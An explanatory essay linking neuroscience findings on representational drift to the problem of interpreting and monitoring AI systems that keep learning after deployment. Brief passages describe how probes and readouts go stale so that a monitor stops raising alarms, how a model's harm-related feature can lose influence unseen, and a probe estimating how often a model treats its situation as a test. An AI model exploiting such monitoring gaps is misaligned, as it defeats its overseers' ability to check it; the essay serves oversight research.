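# Representational drift, continual learning and the interpretation of learned world models

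## What it means to read a world model that keeps learning

Representational drift is a lasting, cumulative change in how neurons encode something, while the thing itself and the animal's performance stay the same. Neuroscientists saw it clearly only once they could record the same cells in an awake animal for weeks or months. A neuron that fires at one spot in a maze may fire at a different spot or fall silent weeks later, though the mouse still runs the maze without trouble.

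Drift also matters for interpreting AI systems. Researchers have begun to read a system's internal activity directly to find out what it has learned or what goals it is pursuing, and nearly all their methods assume that the system stays fixed. Today's language models do stay fixed between updates. A machine that learned as a brain does would keep changing, so a description of its inner workings that was right in March might be wrong by June. How soon the description would become inaccurate, and whether anyone could keep it current, depends a good deal on exactly what changes.

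### Tuning, features and readouts

Neuroscientists have traditionally described a neuron by its tuning, meaning what it responds to, such as lines at a certain angle or an arm moving in a certain direction. The best-known examples are place cells, neurons in the hippocampus (a structure that matters for memory and navigation) that each fire mostly when the animal is in one particular location. A single place cell gives little information about where the animal is, because it fires unreliably and is silent in most of the maze. But the joint activity of a hundred place cells, called a population code, indicates the location quite well. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning continually with representational drift* that recordings often show cells changing their individual tuning while the population continues to carry the same information.

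A readout is any rule that recovers a quantity from neural activity. It is usually a weighted sum, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed number and adds up the results. The reader can be a scientist with a computer or another part of the brain, which uses the animal's location to steer it.

Most of this vocabulary carries over to artificial networks, with units in place of neurons. Interpretability researchers first hoped to find one unit per concept, but mostly found combinations of units instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay survey of the field, gives a toy example in which units 1 and 2 firing together might stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Such combinations let a network represent far more things than it has units. If each unit's activity is a coordinate, the state of the whole network is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions,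 and a feature is a direction in that space that stands for one property of the input. A concept here is a person's interpretation of a feature, and that interpretation can be wrong even though the feature is a fact about the network.

A probe is a readout that someone outside the network fits to detect one property. In Astral Codex Ten's example of a three-unit network, the researcher has the network process many texts about cats, averages the activity, and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from zero to that point is a candidate cat direction, and later activity close to it suggests that cats are involved. In practice, researchers often train a small classifier instead of taking an average, but the result is still a set of fixed weights. The method is crude, but people rely on it. Anthropic used a probe to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos represented its situation as a test, and got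 figures between 8 and 17 percent.

A probe finds only the features that researchers thought to look for, while a feature dictionary tries to list and label every feature in a network. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original activity from that list. A crosscoder does the same for two or more sets of activity at once, such as those from two versions of a model, so that both versions share one list of features.

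These dictionaries have problems even when the model has stopped learning. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature labeled "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. So some labels are wrong from the start, before further learning can make them outdated.

### With and without the freeze

A frozen model is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, no longer change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes present-day language models as going through a sequence of training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. Developers update their models in discrete steps, and each step produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, which they can test before anyone uses it. While a version is in use, the same input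 produces essentially the same activity, so a probe that works on that version keeps working.

In continual learning, a model's weights are no longer frozen. The Initiative's example is an invented coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights shift a little whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its users are working with different weights from the ones evaluators tested. Interpretability has the same problem because a map of a model's features describes a static model, and the Initiative finds no mature methods for tracking how that map changes as the model learns.

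None of this applies to an assistant that only remembers things about its user. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, software has put the name into the model's input, and the weights, and therefore the code in the sense used above, have not changed. Much of what the industry calls continual learning is of this sort. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats it as a matter of managing context, the text given to the model. Another common workaround, which the news outlet Transformer describes in *Teaching AI to learn*, adds small trainable layers on top of a frozen base model. Systems that truly keep learning have so far been toy models compared with commercial ones. In January 2026 the Initiative thought that continual learning in frontier models was still pretty far off, while *Are We in a Continual Learning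 Overhang?* argues that it may be closer than most people assume and warns that a good deal of safety research depends on frozen weights.

### A world model that nobody labeled

The clearest statement of what continual learning would do to interpretation concerns brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that uses learning and decision algorithms like those of the human brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), part of a series on how to make such a system safe, the researcher Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". On this hypothesis, the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum begin life emitting signals that are of no use to the animal, much as a neural network with random weights does, and become useful only through learning within one lifetime. The genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale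 wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, but not the learned content. The exceptions are the hypothalamus and brainstem, which work from birth and provide the innate drives.

The hypothesis is contested. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject it, and Byrnes himself is unsure how far it is from the mainstream. It is relevant to drift in particular because Byrnes counts the hippocampus as part of the cortex. If he is right, place cells are an example of the kind of learned structure that a brain-like AGI would contain, and the animal evidence is somewhat better than a loose analogy.

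A machine's world model, the part that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen, is learned rather than written by a programmer, so its entries have no labels. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary list of ten million numbered nodes and a billion links between them. One link might mean that a certain brand of tire often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but the list wouldn't include that explanation. Concepts people would like the machine to care about, such as curing a disease or being honest, are also somewhere in the list. The same difficulty arose in evolution, because the genome can't contain advance information about which neurons will come to represent "having descendants".

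The system would also keep learning after release. Suppose it has learned that demand curves usually slope down, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. It works out a subtler view that accommodates both, and builds on that view from then on. In a language model, this would change the weights if it happened in training, but only temporarily change the activations if it happened in use. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would learn by the same process before and after release, so training and deployment would no longer be separate phases.

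Some people doubt that a capable machine would need to change its weights. A language model can write notes and read them back, and in the discussion of Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), one commenter argued that stored activity from a long context could serve much the same function as updated weights. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text that contains no trace of linear algebra, then given the textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because its weights would stay the same from page to page, and understanding eigenvectors requires having already absorbed matrices. Nobody has run the experiment. If the commenter is right, a system might learn for months while its weights stay frozen. A probe could then still miss a concept that the system had pieced together in its notes, but the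 representations the probe reads would not drift.

### Four objections

When Byrnes revised the series in early 2026, he added a subsection on interpretability (2.7.1). In his announcement, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says he added it because he had talked to a number of people who thought interpretability alone would solve the safety problem for brain-like AGI.

He grants that, given enough time, people might come to understand any given entry in the world model. But some entries may be impossible to describe. A charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of learned heuristics that are very hard to put into words, and a machine could have many like them. If each entry takes careful study, it is also unclear how anyone would get through millions. The system keeps learning as it runs, so its overseers would have to keep pausing it to re-analyze its world model and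 desires. If they do, they lose to a less careful competitor with 100,000 copies running at full speed.

Byrnes argues that all four problems would remain even if a brain-like world model were easier to read than a language model. People sometimes answer that it would be, and he calls this a red herring. He says he generally favors advancing interpretability and using it as one component of a plan, but he rejects the inference from "interpretability is tractable" to "safety is taken care of".

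The objections have to be judged separately. Vague entries and the sheer number of entries are already problems in frozen models, as the "God" feature shows. For the problem of numbers, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes an answer. It suggests that a world model may store its contents in a consistent format, so that anyone who worked out the format could interpret the whole model at once. This would also help with a model that keeps changing, provided that the format stayed the same as entries were added and removed. But this is a conjecture about how learned knowledge is organized, and relying on it would be a considerable risk.

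Continual learning adds constant change to the list, and the point about competition depends heavily on that change. Pausing is ruinous only if re-analysis requires frequent pauses. Subsection 2.7.1 does not estimate how often pauses would be needed or distinguish between the different things that might be changing.

### What can go stale

The mildest possibility is that a concept moves to different units. Astral Codex Ten describes how training could cause this. If researchers penalize a network during training for activity along its cat direction, but representing cats still helps it with its task, the network may end up storing "cat" somewhere else.

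Suppose a network has two units, and its activity is (1, 0) when some property is fully present. A readout with weights (1, 0) computes 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 and returns 1. If learning then rotates the feature by 60 degrees, the same property at full strength produces (cos 60°, sin 60°), or about (0.5, 0.866), and the old readout returns 0.5. No information has been lost, because the activity vector is as long as before. Rotating the readout by the same 60 degrees restores the answer, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 ≈ 1. Another option is realignment, which keeps the old readout and rotates the activity back by 60 degrees before reading it.

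In general the stale readout returns the cosine of the angle, which falls slowly at first, to 0.98 at 10 degrees and 0.87 at 30, but reaches 0 at 90. A monitor that raised an alarm above 0.7 would stop doing so once the feature had turned a little past 45 degrees. Nor can the rotation be detected from the reading of 0.5, because the original feature at half strength would have produced the same number. A stale readout can also start responding to other features. Suppose a second feature began at (0, 1), where it had no effect on the readout, and rotated along with the first to (−0.866, 0.5). With both properties fully present, the monitor would now show about −0.37 instead of 1.

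The repair is easy in this example because the angle is given. In a real network, researchers have to estimate it using inputs in which they already know the property is present.

The same problem can affect readouts that an AGI itself uses, as well as outside tools. Byrnes has sketched designs in which trained readouts inside the AGI score its plans for, say, human flourishing. He worries that if the programmers froze such a readout while the world model kept learning, it could end up tracking something arbitrary, which would then guide the AGI's choice of plans.

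The concepts themselves can also change. After the system has reconciled its two beliefs about wages, the feature that a researcher labeled "demand curve" may lie exactly where it did, and the probe may still return a normal value of 1. But the system now draws different conclusions from the feature, so the label is out of date. Other concepts will be new. CodeBot might learn exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, and a dictionary built before those conversations would have no entry for them. Turning the readout does not help in either case. Researchers have to interpret the changed or new concepts, which is the slow and expensive part of the work.

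Finally, a system's goals can change while its knowledge stays the same. Byrnes compares this to a newly sworn-in president who means to stay honest but has no reliable way to bind their future self. In the Initiative's more mundane version, users sometimes push back when CodeBot refuses a request, most of them for good reasons, and a system that learns from their satisfaction will gradually refuse less. Its feature for "this could do harm" might keep the same direction and an accurate label but have less influence on the decision, and someone who inspected only the world model would not see the change.

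Of these changes, only the move to different units is representational drift in the strict sense. Van der Veldt and colleagues define drift as a change in the internal representation of a task while inputs, outputs and performance stay constant. The change must also accumulate, so fluctuations that later revert do not count. If performance changes, they call it learning or forgetting. Experimenters who study drift in animals therefore hold the maze or the smell fixed and check that behavior is stable, so their measurements provide evidence mostly about moves between units and much less about new concepts or new motives. Even then, as van der Veldt and colleagues acknowledge, no animal sees and does exactly the same thing on two different days, and some of what looks like drift may be a response to those differences.

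## How much neural codes change while behavior stays the same

Showing that a neuron drifts takes more than two recordings. Suppose a place cell fires ten centimeters from where it fired yesterday. It may be drifting, in which case it will probably be further off next month, or it may be jittering around a fixed spot. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* (Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues, 2017) points out that drift and jitter look the same after one interval, and that distinguishing them requires further recordings of the same cell. Neuroscientists have therefore had to learn to follow individual cells for weeks. Their evidence comes from living brains, mostly those of mice.

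### Following one cell for weeks

Most of these recordings rely on calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give the neuron a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the flashes through a small window in the skull. A two-photon microscope gives sharp images of hundreds or thousands of cells, but it is bulky, so researchers usually have to hold the mouse's head still while it runs on a treadmill. Miniature microscopes mounted on the head let the mouse move freely but produce blurrier images.

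The hard part of measuring this change is confirming that a cell recorded on one day is the same cell recorded on another. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) first identified the cells separately for each day by finding pixels whose brightness rose and fell together. They then matched cells across days by their position and their neighbors, checked every match by eye, and left out any day on which they were unsure of a cell.

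Electrodes record a neuron's electrical pulses, called spikes, directly and with much better timing. But an electrode can shift in the tissue, and the researcher has to recognize each neuron by the shape of its spikes. According to Marks and Goard's *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (2021), electrodes also probably favor neurons that fire often, which can make a population look steadier than it is.

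Experimenters also have to make sure the animal has finished learning before they start recording. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, mice practiced on two tracks for 8 to 11 days before the first recording. The researchers then imaged more than 1,000 cells per mouse every other day for two weeks, and alternated the tracks between morning and afternoon so that effects of the time of day would not be mistaken for differences between the tracks.

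### What the long recordings found

The best-known result concerns place cells in CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus. Ziv and colleagues (2013) tracked thousands of CA1 cells for weeks while mice repeatedly explored a familiar environment. A different set of cells represented the environment each day, and the sets for any two days overlapped by only about 15 to 25 percent. According to Clopath and colleagues, on the first day about 20 percent of all the cells had a place field, the spot where a place cell fires. Of those, only about 25 percent still had one five days later, and about 15 percent thirty days later.

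The cells that came back kept their old place fields, and they were enough to locate the mouse accurately across weeks. So the drift that Ziv and colleagues saw was mostly cells entering and leaving the map. A readout fitted on the first day would lose most of its signal, but the remaining signal would still indicate the correct location.

In the posterior parietal cortex, which helps an animal act on what it sees, some cells also change the location at which they are active. Driscoll and colleagues trained five mice to run down a virtual T-shaped corridor. White or black walls at the start told the mouse which way to turn at the end, and the corridor between the cue and the turn looked the same on every trial. The mice performed the task nearly perfectly, and the researchers imaged them almost daily for about a month. The published dataset contains 182 sessions.

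On any one day, about 29 percent of the active neurons distinguished white trials from black ones. Only about 2 percent of those neurons did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Cells whose activity peaked at one point in the corridor became less likely over time to have a peak within 70 centimeters of it, and over several weeks the probability approached what Driscoll and colleagues got by shuffling the cells' identities at random. They also tried to predict each cell's activity from the mouse's position, movements and trial type. After about 20 days, a cell that had been predictable was more likely to have lost or changed its relationship to those variables than to have kept it, and only about 7 percent of cells stayed consistent throughout. Only 4.7 percent of cells switched from being more active in one kind of trial to being more active in the other. The proportion of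 cells with a peak hardly changed, because other cells gained peaks as some lost them.

The drift matters more because it took place in a part of the brain that the behavior depended on. When the researchers used light to silence the region in a separate group of mice, performance fell from about 85 percent correct to just above chance, and this was still true weeks after the mice had mastered the task.

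The measured change is larger for smell, though the criteria differ. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) cemented a probe with 32 recording sites into each mouse's piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and presented four or eight neutral odors every eighth day. Only 2.8 percent of the neurons responded stably throughout. One set of responses accounted for 94 percent of the variation in another set from the same day, but 52 percent when the sets were eight days apart, 22 percent at 24 days and 8 percent at 32 days. A classifier that used neural activity from the first fifth of a second after a sniff identified the odor 74 percent of the time on the day it was trained and 33 percent of the time a month later, when guessing would have scored 25 percent.

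Schoonover and colleagues also expressed drift as the angle between the population's earlier and later responses to the same odor. This angle grew by about 1 to 1.3 degrees a day, and the curve they fitted leveled off at 89.4 degrees. At 90 degrees the two response patterns are orthogonal, and a readout still aligned with the old direction of a single rotating feature falls to zero.

These mice smelled odors but had no task to perform, so the experiment could not show that behavior survives the drift. In a second experiment, the researchers paired one odor with a foot shock, and five mice continued to recoil from that odor for as long as the recordings lasted. The representation of that odor still drifted by 1.2 degrees a day, compared with 1.0 for neutral odors, a difference well within the noise. The mice's lasting fear of the odor therefore did not depend on a fixed pattern in the piriform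 cortex.

The same cell can also be stable in one respect and drift in another. Every week for five to seven weeks, Marks and Goard showed 12 mice gratings (moving stripes) at twelve orientations and a 30-second natural movie. They filmed neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and scored each neuron with a drift index. The index is (*w* − *b*) / (*w* + *b*), where *w* is the correlation between a neuron's responses to the same stimulus on different trials within a session, and *b* is the same correlation between sessions. A neuron with *w* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.6 scores 0. If *b* falls to 0.2, it scores 0.5, and if *b* falls to 0, it scores 1. Dividing by the sum keeps a neuron that was already noisy from counting as one that drifts.

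Gratings produced little drift. Among neurons tuned to orientation, 96 percent shifted their preferred orientation by at most one of the twelve steps over four to six weeks. In response to the movie, peaks of activity appeared and disappeared, often gradually, and the drift index was higher than for gratings in every later session. Hundreds of neurons responded to both stimuli, and their responses to the gratings stayed stable while their responses to the movie drifted. But three of the 12 mice showed little or no difference between the two stimuli, and in three others the movie responses were less stable from the start but did not become progressively less stable. Most earlier studies of the visual cortex had used only gratings or similarly simple patterns, and had concluded that its neurons were stable.

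### Is it the code that changes?

Several teams reported drift well before these recordings, and many of their colleagues attributed it to experimental error. According to The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, these colleagues suspected that electrodes had slipped and begun to record different cells, or that the analysis was wrong.

For smell, at least, there is good evidence that drift is not just an artifact of losing track of neurons between days. Schoonover and colleagues compared the shape of each neuron's spikes on the first and last days and found a median correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. A more convincing check came from mice that smelled some odors daily and others for the first time halfway through the experiment. Responses to the daily odors drifted by 0.4 degrees a day and responses to the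 newer ones by 0.9, in the same neurons and sessions. Losing track of neurons should have affected both equally. The similarities between responses to different odors also changed, and measuring these doesn't require matching neurons between days.

Changes in the animal are much harder to exclude as a cause of apparent drift. In *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, Sadeh and Clopath (2022) reanalysed public recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory that other researchers had used as evidence of drift in the visual cortex. Mice had watched the same movie in two blocks more than an hour apart, while instruments measured their running speed and pupil width, a sign of arousal. The representation of the movie stayed fairly stable in mice whose state changed little between the blocks, and apparent drift was largest in the mice whose pupils changed most. The relationship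 was weaker in a second dataset with longer blocks, perhaps because the mice had more time to change state within each block.

The recordings fit a model in which the stimulus and the animal's state contribute separately to a neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron fires five times a second for a certain scene, plus three more when the mouse is running. If the mouse sits still one day and runs another, the neuron will fire five times a second on the first day and eight on the second. The neuron responds in the same way to scene and running on both days, but someone who recorded only the scene would conclude that its tuning had changed. Sadeh and Clopath's data spanned hours, so they could not say how much of a month's drift comes from changes in the animal's state.

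In *Hippocampal place codes are gated by behavioral engagement*, Pettit, Yuan and Harvey (2022) found that when mice voluntarily stopped engaging with a virtual navigation task but kept moving through the same environment, their place code degraded extensively. If mice lose interest over a month of daily sessions, that alone could make their place cells seem to drift.

Schoonover and colleagues argue against explanations of this kind because arousal goes up and down, while the changes in smell responses kept accumulating. This argument holds only if behavior doesn't itself drift in one direction, and in people it sometimes does. For *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) had 14 adults look freely at photographs, some of which appeared in every session, in six sessions over about three weeks. The further apart two sessions were,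 the more a person's gaze pattern on the same photograph differed.

The researchers then darkened the parts of each picture that the person had looked at the least and ran the altered pictures through CORnet-S, an artificial network modeled on the primate visual system, with its weights frozen. Activity in all four layers they examined still differed more between sessions that were further apart. To an observer who knew only which photograph was on the screen, this would have looked like representational drift, although the network's code had not changed. The observer could check whether the code had changed by giving the network exactly the same input twice, but no one can do that with an animal.

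Yuan and colleagues recorded eye movements and simulated the rest, so they have shown that shifting gaze could produce drift, but not how much it does. Their explanation would account for the difference between gratings and movies, since a movie offers far more to look at. Marks and Goard had concluded that eye movements could not explain their results, but Yuan and colleagues object that Marks and Goard used only the average pupil position in each session. However, mice lack the small central area of sharp vision that makes human gaze so selective, so it is unclear how far the human result applies to them.

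Driscoll and colleagues had anticipated some of these worries. They included running, position and the visual scene in their predictions of each cell's activity, and they compared trials in which the mice behaved most alike with those in which they behaved least alike. Behavior had only a small effect compared with the change over weeks. The mice also performed almost perfectly on the first few trials of each day, so they were not forgetting the task overnight and relearning it.

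Daniel Dombeck, who led the most direct test so far, on place cells, told IFLScience that neuroscientists had spent a decade debating whether specific neurons store memories stably. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* points out that in experiments in real mazes, the smells or sounds might have differed between visits, or the mouse might have moved faster or slower. Jason Climer, Dombeck and colleagues put mice on a treadmill in a virtual-reality system that let them control several senses at once. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports that place cells kept drifting over days even when the surroundings and the behavior were highly reproducible, and that the remaining differences in either had no detectable effect on the rate of drift.

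Touchstone (2025) wrote in the University of Illinois's announcement that each journey along the same path activated different neurons. This may overstate the turnover, because the drift was uneven and the more excitable cells changed less.

This experiment makes it hard to attribute the drift of place cells only to careless controls. The evidence for drift in the visual cortex is weaker, because nobody has yet held gaze and arousal equally constant there for weeks. The rate of drift in virtual reality may also be unrepresentative. In *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, mice with their heads held still moved around a real track floating on air. Their place fields changed about as fast as in virtual reality, and significantly faster than in mice that explore freely. Holding the head still may therefore speed up the change, whether the environment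 is real or virtual.

### Codes that hold still

Some neurons barely drift, such as head direction cells, which each fire when the animal faces a particular direction. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* describes a study by Adrien Peyrache and colleagues in which these cells kept their preferred directions while mice explored a circular enclosure five days a week for four weeks. In a new enclosure, the cells settled on preferred directions within a single visit and still had them when the mice returned four weeks later.

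When the mice instead visited four enclosures once a week each, individual cells' preferred directions drifted somewhat, but the angles between them stayed the same, so the compass had turned as a whole. This code is one of the steadiest known in the mouse brain, yet it feeds into the hippocampus, which has one of the least steady. Peyrache thinks of the compass as a "rigid backbone" on which more flexible responses can build.

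Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the work, cautions that the researchers excluded cells that lost their response from one day to the next. He considers the method valid but does not think it demonstrates an absence of drift. The objection is serious because the same rule might have made Ziv's place cells look stable too, since the ones that kept firing kept their fields. Smaller recordings suggest the same stability as Peyrache's. *Nucleus reuniens of the thalamus contains head direction cells* reports no change in preferred direction in 22 such cells followed for at least two days, but only three of them could be followed for two weeks or more.

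Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work in which bats flying fixed routes kept exceptionally stable spatial tuning, which suggests that spatial codes don't always drift. It is hard to attribute this stability to regular behavior alone, because the mice in Climer and Dombeck's experiment also behaved very regularly and their place cells still drifted. The two species may differ, or flying a habitual route may place demands on the code that running along a virtual track does not.

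Neurons in monkeys' face patches, small areas of visual cortex that respond to faces, keep their preferences for months. The Transmitter's survey of the field mentions a 2014 study that followed some of these neurons for up to a year and found hardly any drift. Most mouse experiments cover only about a month. O'Leary suggests that monkeys may need stable representations of faces more than rodents do.

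In songbirds, the stability of neural activity can depend on how the bird is using a skill. An adult zebra finch sings one well-learned song with very little variation, and neurons in a region called HVC control its timing. According to van der Veldt and colleagues, HVC activity drifts after sleep and when the bird sings by itself, as if practicing, but hardly drifts during stereotyped performances. A study of birdsong could therefore find either drift or stability, depending on when the researchers recorded. Earlier imaging reviewed by Clopath and colleagues found that individual HVC neurons were highly variable while the population's average activity stayed the same.

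### Fast regions and slow regions

Van der Veldt and colleagues combined many such findings into a rough picture of how drift varies across the brain. It is fastest in the hippocampus, fast in association areas such as the parietal cortex, and slower in regions close to sensory input or motor output. They suggest that each stage of processing adds its own drift to the drift that reaches it, which would explain why regions far from both input and output change most.

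Smell fits the idea that drift accumulates from one processing stage to the next. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that neurons in the bulb, the first relay between the nose and the piriform cortex, respond to odors in a relatively stable way over months. In the piriform cortex, almost none of the odor response lasts 32 days. But the piriform is itself a primary sensory area, so sensory areas don't always drift slowly. Schoonover and colleagues suspect that the piriform drifts quickly because its wiring is unusually unstructured.

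The amount of drift varies widely even within the hippocampus. Clopath and colleagues describe recordings from rats in which the population code did not drift in CA3, drifted a great deal in CA2, and was in between in CA1. Dong, Madar and Sheffield (2021), in *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience*, also found steadier place fields in CA3 than in CA1 when they imaged mice in new virtual environments. Their mice were still becoming familiar with the environments, so some of the change was learning. The same reservation applies to one of the longest recordings of place cells, in which Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed thousands of place fields for up to 56 days. In *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, they report that fields formed, persisted and vanished, but the mice were getting better at their mazes over the same period.

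Clopath and colleagues report changes in the primary visual cortex that do not accumulate. Neurons there differ in how strongly they respond to each eye, and this preference varied more between sessions than within one. But sessions 12 to 14 days apart were as similar as sessions four days apart, so each neuron's preference fluctuated around a fixed value.

The evidence on drift in the motor cortex conflicts. One group recorded continuously for weeks and months while rats performed a learned lever task, and found the activity essentially free of drift. Another imaged mice as they used their whiskers to detect objects, and found that a readout fitted to an early session did progressively worse on later ones. Clopath and colleagues think some of the disagreement comes from how well the animals had mastered their tasks, since activity tends to become more consistent with training, and some from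 the depth at which researchers record. A ranking of brain regions by drift that compares rats pressing levers with mice sniffing odors will always partly reflect differences between the experiments.

### What neuroscientists still dispute

About 100 neuroscientists attended a four-day meeting on drift at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. When the organizers had them vote on a series of claims at the start, five thought that drift was largely a measurement artifact or the result of weak statistics and poor analysis. By the end, The Transmitter reports, nobody definitely held that view any longer. The attendees had chosen to come to a meeting about drift, so the votes probably overstate agreement among neuroscientists in general.

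Researchers agree less about what counts as drift. Tobias Rose of the University of Bonn, who co-wrote the 2017 review, points out that they use the word both when a cell's preference shifts and when only the strength of its response changes. He has presented evidence that some of the drift in the visual cortex of mice comes from changes in where the mice look. To rule out all such causes, experimenters would also have to record facial movements, pupils, sounds and posture, and Rose asks where they should stop.

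David Leopold of the National Institute of Mental Health doubts that anyone should have expected neurons to respond identically to identical conditions, since the brain's function is to adapt even when no formal learning is going on. He is unenthusiastic about a framework that gives a special name to every departure from that expectation.

The neuroscientists also disagreed about why drift happens. Some voted that it is an unavoidable side effect of ongoing learning, and others that it is a way of encoding information.

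## Why neural codes drift

Several causes of drift are plausible, and most would produce the same slow change over weeks. The cause matters for machines because a digital system would share only some of them. To separate the causes, researchers have to vary one thing at a time, such as how long a mouse runs or what it sees between sessions. Their experiments have been on mice and rats, and the theories come from small simulated networks.

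### Synapses that change on their own

Neurons influence each other through synapses, whose strengths act like the weights in an artificial network. Many synapses are short-lived. In the hippocampus they can all be replaced within a month, according to Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, although some in the cortex last much longer. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, attribute part of this change to chance events inside the synapse, such as proteins being replaced and receptors moving. These events continue even when the neurons are inactive. Eppler and colleagues cite a proposal that the random changes are at least as large as those caused by learning.

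If random turnover alone caused drift, a neuron's tuning should wander in no particular direction, whatever the animal experienced. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) tested this on neurons that prefer edges at a particular angle. In mice with normal vision, the preferred angle moved by a median of about 0.3 degrees a day. For four weeks, other mice wore goggles whose cylindrical lenses left only one orientation visible.

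Experience turned the drift in the neurons' preferences toward the orientation the mice could still see, but left its size about the same as it would have been without goggles. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the directions of change among the neurons in their analysis, the shift toward the visible orientation disappeared, while shuffling the sizes of the changes made little difference. After the goggles came off, the preferences largely drifted back.

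Under the strict definition of drift, which requires constant input, the change in the mice wearing goggles counts as learning. Bauer and colleagues call both changes drift because they suspect that the same synaptic mechanisms cause them. In their model, each update changes a synapse's weight *w* by *ρ*(*w*) × (*kH* + *ξ*). *H* is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together, and *k* scales it. *ξ* is random change, and *ρ*(*w*) makes strong synapses change more than weak ones.

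Most of the drift in this model comes from *ξ*. With normal vision, a neuron keeps receiving the inputs that shaped its preference, so *H* pulls it back toward that preference. With goggles, the same learning rule pulls it toward the one orientation still visible. Learning therefore slows drift in an unchanging environment. Some evidence from the hippocampus also supports this. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which blocking protein synthesis, or the NMDA receptors that many forms of learning require, made place fields less stable from day to day.

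Software has no counterpart to the random turnover of synapses, because a stored weight keeps its value until a program overwrites it. But continued learning introduces its own randomness, which in theory is enough to make a code drift.

### Many settings, one output

There are usually many good ways to set a network's weights, so random changes to them need not ruin its performance. A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The first weight, *a*, multiplies the input to give the hidden unit's activity, and the second, *b*, multiplies that activity to give the output. If the task is to reproduce the input, *a* × *b* must equal 1. The weights could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0.5, or 4 and 0.25. With each of these pairs, an input of 1 produces an output of 1, but the hidden unit's activity is 1, 2 or 4 respectively.

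Now suppose that the weights are 1 and 1, and noise pushes *a* up to 1.1, which makes the output 10 percent too high. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so it lowers both weights until they settle at about 1.05 and 0.95. The output is correct again, but *a* has not gone back to 1. Learning has removed only the part of the disturbance that affected the output, and the next disturbance starts from the new weights.

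These leftovers accumulate as a random walk. Suppose a place field moves 1 centimeter left or right each day with equal probability. After one day, its mean squared displacement is 1. After two days, the four equally likely paths end at −2, 0, 0 and 2, so the mean is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2. After three days, it is 3. The mean squared displacement grows in proportion to time, so the typical distance grows with the square root of time, reaching 5 centimeters after 25 days and 10 after 100.

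The diffusion constant, *D*, measures how fast this happens. For a random walk along a line, the mean squared displacement after time *t* is 2*Dt*, so *D* here is 0.5 square centimeters per day. If a field instead lands at random 1 centimeter to either side of a fixed spot each day, its mean squared displacement between any two days is 2 square centimeters, however far apart the days are. A field that moves 1 centimeter in the same direction every day has a squared displacement of 625 square centimeters after 25 days, compared with a mean of 25 for the random walk.

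*Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models* (Qin, Farashahi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to networks with learning rules that a brain could plausibly use. Each synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. The output neurons also learn to inhibit one another, which keeps them from all responding to the same thing. The network's objective is to give similar inputs similar patterns of activity. In the simplest version, rotating all the patterns together leaves their similarities unchanged, so the network has a continuum of equally good codes, and noise moves it through them.

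Another version develops neurons that each respond to a limited range of positions, as place cells do. For a single such neuron, with positions arranged in a ring, Qin and colleagues derived an approximate diffusion constant:

*D* ≈ *η*²/2 + 8*ησ*²

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and *σ*² is the amount of random noise added to the synapses. The first term arises because the network receives one randomly chosen input at a time, and each update pulls it slightly toward that input. With *η* = 0.01 and *σ*² = 0.0001, the two terms are 0.00005 and 0.000008, so removing the synaptic noise would leave 86 percent of the drift. Doubling the learning rate would make *D* about 3.7 times as large, and setting it to zero, as in a frozen model, would stop the drift.

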